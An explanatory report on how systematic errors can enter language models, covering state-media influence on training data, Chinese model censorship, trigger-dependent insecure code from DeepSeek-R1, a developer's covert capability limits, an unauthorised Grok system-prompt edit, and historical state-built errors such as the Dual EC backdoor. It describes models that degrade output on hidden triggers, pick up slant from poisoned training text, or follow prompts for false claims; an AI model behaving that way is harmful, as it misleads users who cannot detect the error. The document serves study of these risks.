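# Can developers or governments build systematic errors into large language models?

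## What is a systematic error in a language model, and where can it get in?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all run on such models. People use them to look things up, summarise the news, draft contracts and write software, and some of the output is wrong. Many of these errors are inconsistent, and the answer changes when the question is asked again. A systematic error goes in the same direction each time the model receives a certain kind of input, so asking again does not remove it. The set of inputs that produce a particular systematic error is called the error class, which can be as narrow as a single name or as wide as a language.

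A developer could put an error of this kind into a model on purpose. A government could demand one, or publish text that produces one. An error could also get in without anyone intending it. Where it gets in depends on how developers make the model and serve it to users.

### From web text to answer

Developers start by collecting text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about the model Claude Opus 5, puts the amount at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text comes from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Anthropic's own web crawler, licensed and other private datasets, printed matter, the chats of users who permit it, and other AI models. Anthropic then filters it, for instance to remove illegal material. The developer decides what to collect and what to discard, but it does not control what people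 publish on the web, and those people include governments and others who may want crawlers to collect their text. Anthropic describes the crawled sites only by type, such as technical documentation and reference sites, so an outsider cannot learn from the summary whether a given newspaper is included.

In pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers (also called weights) that determine its output, to better predict each next token in this text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this stage in full for its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, from which the developer drew a mix of about 6 trillion. At least a third of the cleaned text therefore never reached the model, and the developer's selection rules determined what was left out. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens,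 chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. All this took about 47 of the 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter version needed.

Post-training took the other nine days. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual steps of post-training. The developer first trains the model on example requests with good answers. Then people compare answers and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward without a human judge. The developer can shift the model's answers by changing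 what scores well, but it doesn't do all the judging itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company trains toward a document of values that it calls a constitution, and it engages crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers.

After training, the developer, or any company that builds a product on the developer's model, can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Rewriting these requires no training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's published rules for model behaviour, explains which instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. In the same post, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity", but the promise covers only its own products,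 such as ChatGPT. Anthropic reports that, when the harm seems low, Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts that ask for false claims more often than the company's recent models do.

The last stage is filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block or divert some of them. The provider also controls these. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so two people can ask the same weights the same question and get different answers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the user can drop the provider's prompt and filters, but the download still includes whatever pretraining and post-training left in the weights.

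### Why asking again removes only random error

The distinction between random and systematic error comes from the science of measurement, where the total error is the sum of the two. The JCGM, the international committee that keeps the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and its average over many repetitions is generally assumed to be zero. Averaging many measurements therefore shrinks the random error toward zero but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

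Language models give answers instead of readings, so the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote. Take yes-or-no questions and a model that errs at random on 10% of its answers, each try independent of the last. Someone asks five times and goes with the majority, which is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The error rate falls from 10% to about 0.9%. But if a model is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the other 10%, its error rate stays at 10% no matter how many times it answers each question. Both models score 90% on an ordinary test that includes each question once, so the test does not distinguish them.

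Real models lie between these two cases. The vote works because of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about independent voters who are each right more often than wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that the theorem's guarantee fails when errors aren't independent, and *Odds Law* (2026) proves a result that replaces it. Let S be everything the votes have in common, which includes the question and the weights when one model answers repeatedly, and let p(S) be the chance that a single answer is right. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. When p(S) is below one half, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. For example, if a model is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority vote of five answers is wrong 68% of the time.

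*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of them for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly because it improved a lot on a few problems.

More capable models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to remove by voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two open-weight models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. For each problem, he measured the chance that two wrong answers were the same. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. It also made wrong answers less frequent,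 and the two effects roughly cancelled, so voting did not become less useful overall. However, agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct than it appears.

Majority voting can also help show whether an error is systematic. Models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) took majority votes over repeated answers and concluded from their effect that this gap came mostly from random scatter rather than a systematic error tied to language.

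The difference between random and systematic errors matters in practice to anyone who relies on many model answers at once. Social scientists, for example, now use models to label thousands of texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that random mislabelling mainly makes real relationships harder to detect, while systematic mislabelling can mislead researchers even in large samples.

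### What such errors look like

The most obvious form is refusal, when a model declines to answer or changes the subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. A typical refusal, from the Chinese model ChatGLM, was an apology that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information. A similar form is omission, when a model answers but leaves out the key fact.

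Slant is an error of emphasis or judgement that favours one party without an outright false statement. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". A fact-checker might find little in that answer that is false.

False statements are easier to catch. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. One such answer is weak evidence of a systematic error, because all models sometimes invent biographies. The non-Chinese models in the same test gave completely inaccurate answers 6 to 10% of the time. An error has to recur across a class of questions before we can call it systematic.

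Some errors appear only when the input contains a trigger, which may have nothing to do with the task. The security company CrowdStrike had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write code. According to Lawfare, 19% of its replies to plain requests contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model. The testers then added irrelevant details, such as that the code was for an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, in one case raising the rate of vulnerable code by almost 50% over the baseline. A user who never mentions these subjects would not encounter the problem.

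### Where they come from

Some systematic errors are deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests about building frontier AI systems triggered weakened answers, and the model did not notify users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, such requests now go to a different model.

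Others are accidents. OpenAI writes that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that contradicts OpenAI's own rules, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model to write insecure code. In the same passage CrowdStrike, which did not train the model, conjectures that training for political conformity taught it to associate certain names with negative characteristics, and that this affected the code it wrote.

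A state can also require an error. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu think compliance with such rules is an important reason why Chinese models refuse more political questions, but they say their comparison cannot establish the cause.

Finally, a model can pick up an error from its training text. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some events largely absent from Chinese text online. A model trained on that text therefore learns little about those events.

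These origins overlap. A developer that obeys a censorship law acts deliberately, and a company may inherit an error that a government planted. Whether an error is deliberate also depends on whose intent is considered. The Decoder (2025) reported that a change on 14 May 2025 to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and that nobody had authorised it. Whoever made the edit presumably intended it, but by xAI's account the company did not.

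The form of an error does not show where it came from either. A model that describes censorship as lawful management might do so because of state newspapers in its training data, examples in post-training or a line in the system prompt, and the user would see the same sentence in each case.

### Wrong compared with what?

An error is measured against a reference value. For a systematic error, the JCGM allows this to be a true value, the value of a very accurate measurement standard, or a value fixed by convention. A model's answer about Liu Xiaobo's nationality can be checked against the truth, but there is no true answer to whether a government's policy is justified, or at least none that the parties to the dispute would accept.

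A developer's published rules can serve as a conventional standard for what counts as an error. OpenAI argues that there is often no single morally correct answer for a model to find, and that publishing the intended behavior at least lets people tell a bug from an intended feature. People can use this standard to catch a company that departs from its own rules, but it doesn't address a slant in the rules themselves.

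The remaining method is to compare how a model treats similar cases, for example with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ in only one feature. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), a machine-written entry in that organisation's AI incident monitor, summarises research in which models from four American companies readily criticised leaders of democratic countries but often refused to criticise China's president, Xi Jinping. If the requests were otherwise alike, the models treated the leaders unequally, and an observer can establish this without deciding how much criticism is right. But the comparison cannot show which answer is wrong. It also depends on the cases being alike. Two leaders with different records should not get identical write-ups, so people who dispute the records will also disagree about what the test shows.

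### One model in place of many sources

Newspapers, teachers and reference books also make systematic errors. Suppose that newspapers get a certain kind of story wrong one time in ten, independently of one another. Someone who reads three of them will find all three wrong only once in a thousand stories, and when just one or two are wrong, the reader will usually notice that they disagree. If all three take the story from the same model, and it has the same error rate, they will all be wrong one time in ten and the reader will see no disagreement. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyzed a version of this problem in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because the decision-makers who share it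 make the same mistakes.

Consulting a second company's model is a limited check, because models from different companies often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. The paper's possible explanations are overlapping web text, similar post-training and similar architecture. *Odds Law* shows that if γ is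 the correlation between votes, n votes concentrate no more sharply than n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes, which never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.75, that limit is fewer than two independent votes for any number of models.

How alarming such figures are depends on how much agreement one expected. Some questions are hard for everybody, and people also choose tempting wrong options. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that findings of excessive agreement can change drastically depending on the baseline for independence and the choice of models and questions. Human sources are not independent either, since newspapers copy from the same wire agencies.

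Centralisation makes errors easier to correct. A provider that fixes a hosted model fixes it for all its users at once, as Anthropic did within days of releasing Fable 5, whereas a mistake in a hundred textbooks remains in the copies already printed. Open-weight models are more like the textbooks, because the copies people have already downloaded keep the error.

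## How have states built errors into earlier information systems?

Before language models existed, governments sometimes put deliberate errors into a map, price index or make of cipher machine that many people relied on. Six cases are well documented. Governments were open about the policy in two of them and kept it secret in the other four, where outsiders discovered it by taking their own measurements, by analysing the design or through a leak.

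| System | Years | Policy | How outsiders learned of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS signals | 1990–2000 | Open | Official policy |
| Chinese maps (GCJ-02) | 2002 to the present | Open | Official requirement |
| Soviet public maps | Late 1930s–1988 | Secret | Independent comparison in the 1960s, official admission in 1988 |
| Argentine inflation figures | 2007–2015 | Secret | Independent measurement |
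| Dual EC random-number standard | 2006–2014 | Secret | Technical analysis, public from 2007, then a leak in 2013 |
| Crypto AG cipher machines | 1970 to the 2000s | Secret | Leak in 2020 |

### Errors as open policy

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals and the orbital data they carry. From 25 March 1990, the United States made both slightly wrong for civilians, a practice it called Selective Availability. *GPS SA Event QAs*, a government question-and-answer sheet, gives the resulting horizontal error as up to about 100 metres 95% of the time. The alterations followed a code, so government-authorised users could remove them.

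The error fluctuated in a way that kept a receiver from quickly averaging it out. But it worked only against a receiver operating alone, because a second receiver at a known position could measure the error and send a correction.

The government could also adjust the size of the error. It set the error to zero in September 1990 to support Operation Desert Storm, the war against Iraq, and restored it in July 1991, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. In the White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000), he promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, the government decided in 2007 to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

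China still requires an error in maps. The *Surveying and Mapping Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) puts all surveying and mapping in the country under state rules, and regulators require approved map services to use GCJ-02, a coordinate system that shifts every location. Geoawesome's *Why is China messing with our GPS coordinates?* gives the shift as up to 500 metres in any direction and traces the system to the Cold War. HackerNoon, a site for contributed technology articles, gives an average shift of 300 to 500 metres and dates the system to 2002.

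An approved map application shifts the streets and the user's position together, so they still line up. The error appears only when someone plots unshifted satellite positions on the map. Geoawesome cites a pilot who was flying into a Chinese city when the plane's GPS showed the runway well away from where the other instruments showed it.

The errors that states disclosed did less damage than secret errors of the same size would have, because people could allow for them. A ship's captain who knows that a position may be off by 100 metres can keep further from the rocks.

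### Errors found by measuring the same thing

The Soviet Union published distorted maps without warning the people who used them. In the late 1930s Stalin, expecting a German invasion, put the country's map makers under the NKVD, the security police, and ordered them to introduce errors. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Moscow to Place Nation on Right Road After Faking Maps*, cartographers moved roads, rivers and cities, left out some towns, and put wrong house numbers on city plans. They also made accurate maps for the government, and anyone who disclosed their contents risked up to eight years in prison.

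Theodore Shabad, an American journalist who edited the journal *Soviet Geography*, noticed the distortion in the 1960s. He compared new Soviet atlases with old maps and found places that had apparently moved by as much as 200 miles. Some cities also moved with each edition, and some towns disappeared and later came back. Consistent errors would have been harder to detect by comparing editions, but the old maps would still have revealed them.

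The Soviet Union officially admitted in 1988 that it had falsified maps. Viktor Yashchenko, the chief Soviet cartographer, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that his office had received "masses of complaints", according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Direction for Glasnost*. By then American satellites could photograph the whole country in detail, so the falsified maps mainly misled Soviet citizens and tourists. The only accurate maps in public use were based on CIA maps.

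Argentina's inflation figures are the best-measured case. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics office, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Private economists and provincial governments soon reported much higher inflation than INDEC did. The government replied that these estimates used small, unrepresentative samples, and in 2011 it threatened several economists with fines and jail if they kept publishing.

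Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, avoided both problems by using software to read the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket each day from October 2007 to March 2011. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016), in *The Billion Prices Project*, point out that this could be done from abroad, where the government could not fine anyone.

The index is simple to build. For each product, divide today's price by yesterday's to get a ratio r. For a category with n products, such as milk, take the geometric mean of the ratios:

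R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Multiplying the daily values of R together gives a price index I for the category. The overall index is the weighted average of the categories,

S = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where the weights w are the government's own figures for how much each category counts. Cavallo compared S with the official index for the same kinds of goods, so the two differed mainly in where the prices came from.

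A gap between Argentina's online and official inflation figures might have shown only that supermarket websites are a poor guide to inflation, so Cavallo made the same comparison in four other countries. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% by the online index and 3.19% by the official one. In Venezuela, where prices rose much faster, the online figure was 27.43% and the official one 29.38%. The two indexes also matched well in Brazil and Colombia over the whole period. In Argentina, however, the online figure was 20.14% and the official one 8.38%. Over three and a half years, Argentina's online index more than doubled while its official index rose 35%.

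To check whether the supermarket was unusual, Cavallo tried a second one with richer customers, then only goods under government price controls, then a basket of 45 basic foods matched to the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. The gap between online and official price increases remained each time. The price of the food basket rose 91% online but 31% in the official figures. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, food prices jumped online, but the official food index hardly moved.

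The supermarket and official inflation series agreed on when inflation sped up and slowed down. This makes it less likely that the supermarket was unrepresentative, because an unrepresentative retailer's prices should differ first in their short-term movements. The agreement also suggests how the official figures were falsified. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official series by taking one third of the inflation he observed each day. He thinks it was probably easier to change the total, which only a handful of people saw, than to alter thousands of individual prices. The official figure was too low by an average of 0.84 percentage points a month, and later releases did not make up the difference.

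The error spread to other statistics that used the index. Extreme poverty in early 2011 was 6.69% of the population when calculated with the online prices, but 2.5% with the index. The government did not seem to rely on its own inflation figure. It raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits Cavallo's estimate much better than INDEC's.

Who ordered this is partly a matter for the courts. Buenos Aires Times' *Guillermo Moreno sentenced to three years in jail for INDEC data falsification* (2024) reports conditional sentences for Moreno, the former trade secretary, and for Beatriz Paglieri, his appointee as head of the price index. According to La Voz, the judges found that Moreno had pressed INDEC officials for confidential data and for changes in method between Easter 2006 and January 2007. The offences were abuse of authority and destruction of public records, and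 the appeal court declined to add a charge of falsifying documents. In La Nación's *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel*, Moreno says that he was cleared of manipulating data. The conviction may yet be annulled. Cappiello (2026), in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*, reports that the appeal court has told the trial court to review whether too much time had passed. The case covers events only up to January 2007, so it does not settle who set the figures in the following years.

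The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013 for inaccurate price and GDP data. Cavallo and Rigobon date the end of the manipulation to December 2015, when a new government took office. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016 (IMF, 2016).

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked many countries' reported GDP growth against satellite records of their light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Differences in urbanisation, electrification and economic structure did not explain the gap, which was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Because the estimate is an average,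 it cannot show which government altered its figures in which year, whereas Cavallo's daily prices could do this for Argentina.

### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Outsiders can check price indexes and maps against the prices and places they describe. An encryption system, however, can contain an error in its design, and its output may look normal to everyone except the designer.

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. They usually start with a little true randomness and stretch it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator stores a secret number called its state. For each request, it computes an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output and the secret keys made from those outputs.

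Dual EC was a generator of this kind. NIST, the American standards institute, adopted it in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a curve whose points obey a rule of addition, so that adding a point P to itself s times gives another point on the curve, sP. Computing sP from s is easy, while working back from sP to s is computationally hard. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x(…) means the first coordinate of a point, then one step of the generator is

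output: r = x(sQ)

next state: s′ = x(sP)

An eavesdropper who sees r can use the equation of the curve to reconstruct the point sQ. That does not reveal s, so the next state should be safe. But suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. One multiplication turns a public output into the generator's secret. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, which costs the holder of d at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 guesses.

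Mathematically, a suitable d exists for the standard's P and Q, but it was unclear whether anybody had it. Choosing d first and computing P from Q is easy, but finding d afterwards from the two points is as hard as breaking the elliptic curve's security. Testing the output cannot show whether somebody kept d, because the generator produces the same numbers either way.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed where the points came from. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the standards project, about the origin of Q. Johnson answered that it was essentially "the public key for some random private key". He added that another way of generating Q would have made it much harder for anyone to know d, but that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had blocked it and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote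 a decade later that he had missed the significance of Johnson's answer.

Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had found the problem by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it the same year to ANSI, another American standards body. NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But the appendix advised against doing so, and a separate rule denied official certification to anyone who did.

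Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, announced the possible back door in August 2007. NIST replied to one critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard. NIST had already revised the algorithm in March of that year. In the 2006 version, a program that mixed extra input into the state often broke the attacker's calculation by accident. The revision made the calculation work again by updating the state once more after each request. The official reason for this extra update was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have given the same protection without repairing the back door.

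The evidence about intent came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In September 2013 the *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in its software library. NIST dropped the algorithm from its recommendations in 2014.

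Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a different account that year. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. He also said that no one had shown a working attack using their own parameters, but a team that included Bernstein and colleagues had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. The team did not have the real d, so they replaced the points with ones for which they knew d. They then recovered the state behind an encrypted web connection in about 2.4 seconds for one RSA library and around an hour for another. This proves that the holder of d could have read such traffic, but not that the NSA did.

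### A company that two intelligence agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments in about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to SecurityWeek. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They rigged its machines so that they could read what customers sent. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American code-breakers processed came from these machines, according to an internal CIA history cited in a news report archived by CIMPLE (2020).

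The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, investigated after the story broke. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), describes the exported devices as "weak", meaning an attacker could break the encryption with realistic effort. The Americans carried on after the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993.

The Swiss intelligence service had learned the truth in the autumn of 1993 but did not warn anyone. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the machines itself, which it later did with American consent. The service kept its knowledge from the political leadership even while the police were investigating the company in 1994 and 1995. The police gave up without establishing who owned it. The committee found that no defence minister before the one then in office had known of the operation.

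The committee assumes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to Switzerland. Because the manufacturer was in Switzerland, Swiss authorities could examine the devices they bought and even influence the design. The company sold different machines to foreign customers. A Swiss test of one of Switzerland's own machines would therefore have correctly found no weakness in it.

The CIA's own records exposed the operation. American officials wrote a history of it after 2000, and a copy reached the German side around 2005. Swiss and German broadcasters and the *Washington Post* obtained that version and reported on it in February 2020, half a century after the purchase. The committee found some details about Switzerland wrong but did not doubt that the document was authentic.

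### What Chinese censors delete

The governments in these cases mostly supplied wrong information. Censors instead remove information, which makes what remains misleading. Research on social media found that Chinese censors do not mainly target criticism of the government.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after users wrote them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors removed discussion of events that had brought people together offline or might do so, such as protests, even when the writer supported the government. Posts that criticised the state, its leaders and its policies, some in vicious terms, were no more likely to disappear than others.

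In an observational study like this, posts about protests may differ from other posts in ways that the researchers did not measure. The study also misses any post that an automatic filter stops before publication. The same three researchers dealt with both problems in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites, submitted posts with randomly assigned content, tracked which ones were censored, and found the same pattern.

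These findings describe the early 2010s, and the censors' priorities may have changed since. Still, they give a reason not to assume what a censored body of text lacks. At that time, it could contain many complaints about corrupt officials but very little about a demonstration against one of them. Finding out whether language models reproduce such a pattern requires testing the models.

### Why the known cases may mislead

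These errors often continued long after people discovered them. Soviet maps stayed false for two decades after Shabad noticed, and Argentina kept publishing its figures for years after economists had stopped believing them. Dual EC was still available in dozens of commercial software libraries six years after the public warning, even though most cryptographers considered it defunct. The Soviet and Argentine errors ended when the government changed its policy or lost power.

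The record also includes only operations that were exposed. The Crypto AG operation stayed secret for fifty years although people in three intelligence services knew about it, and it might still be secret if nobody had written an internal history. We can't estimate from the six known cases how many others exist, or tell from them which states do this most. American agencies were involved in three of the six, but the United States also has newspapers that print classified memos and laws that force agencies to release documents. A state without these could run the same kinds of operations and leave much less evidence.

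People could check most of these errors against something outside the system. Cavallo could look up the price of milk, and Shabad had old maps. Even for Dual EC, the mathematics was public. A language model's judgements, unlike its factual statements, often can't be checked this way.

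## Can a state influence a model it does not control?

The Chinese government has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, but it writes, selects and censors a good deal of the Chinese text that a web crawler finds. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), is the most thorough test of whether this affects American models. It reports five studies on China and a sixth on 37 other countries. The paper uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it.

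### Finding the text

The first study looked for such text in CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web pages derived from Common Crawl, with almost 190 million documents in Chinese. It compared these documents with two existing sets of state-coordinated text. One contained 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, appear to have run on orders from the central government between 2012 and 2022. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

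To compare two documents, the authors counted every sequence of five words in each. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts and |a| is √(a · a). The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The authors treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants who read pairs just above this cutoff judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

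About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The paper notes that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts state text wherever it was copied but identifies Wikipedia documents only by web address, which leaves out copies of its articles on other sites. When the paper matches Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio falls to about 12.

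Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the documents shared only some passages with a state article, which suggests that official wording spreads as people reuse it. A developer that blocked every known government and news site would still collect most of this text.

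OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested their models directly. Models can sometimes recite passages that occurred many times in training. The study used 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. It gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn the model's continuation into the real ending. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones.

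Official language is formulaic, so perhaps the models guessed the endings without having trained on the articles. To check, the authors looked at how each opening continues in ordinary Chinese web text. If its possible endings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the opening is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

which is zero when there is only one ending. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, many of which seem to be disclaimers that websites copy from one another. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess. The models also completed some longer passages from widely reprinted articles, such as a report introducing Xi's New Year address for 2018.

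### Adding scripted news to a model

A model may be able to recite a slogan without becoming more favourable to whoever coined it. Training large models from scratch with and without the state's text would directly test whether the text makes them more favourable, but this is too expensive. The third study instead used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese.

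The researchers continued the model's pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first was scripted news. The second was other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first by broad topic, year and length. The third was general web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training, mostly in English, so it could answer questions.

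They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the altered model's answers with the original's and picked the one more favourable to China each time, so 50% would mean no change. After 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also pushed the answers in China's favour, but less strongly.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on extra web text answered yes. The version trained on ordinary state-controlled news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

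The difference between the three sets is better evidence than the 80%. All three were in Chinese, and two came from state-controlled newspapers, so neither the language nor the kind of newspaper can explain the extra effect of the scripts. However, the articles were matched by categories as broad as local politics, so the scripted ones may still have dealt more with leaders and their achievements.

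The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. English answers changed slightly too.

An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that commercial models learn from state text mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this small model got almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of the Chinese web's text about leaders and institutions, but they agreed that the experiment was only suggestive. It probably exaggerates the effect, because text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more. The result held up with Llama 3.1, a newer model. It weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a developer that tunes its model in many languages may unintentionally remove part of the slant.

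### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government when the question is in Chinese. The fourth study tested this with paired prompts. In the first part, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, such as whether a given leader was a dictator. They saw both answers translated into a single language, so they could not tell which came from the Chinese question. They rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing.

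A further test used models as judges to cover more questions and more systems. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Correcting the judges' verdicts against human labels changed the results little.

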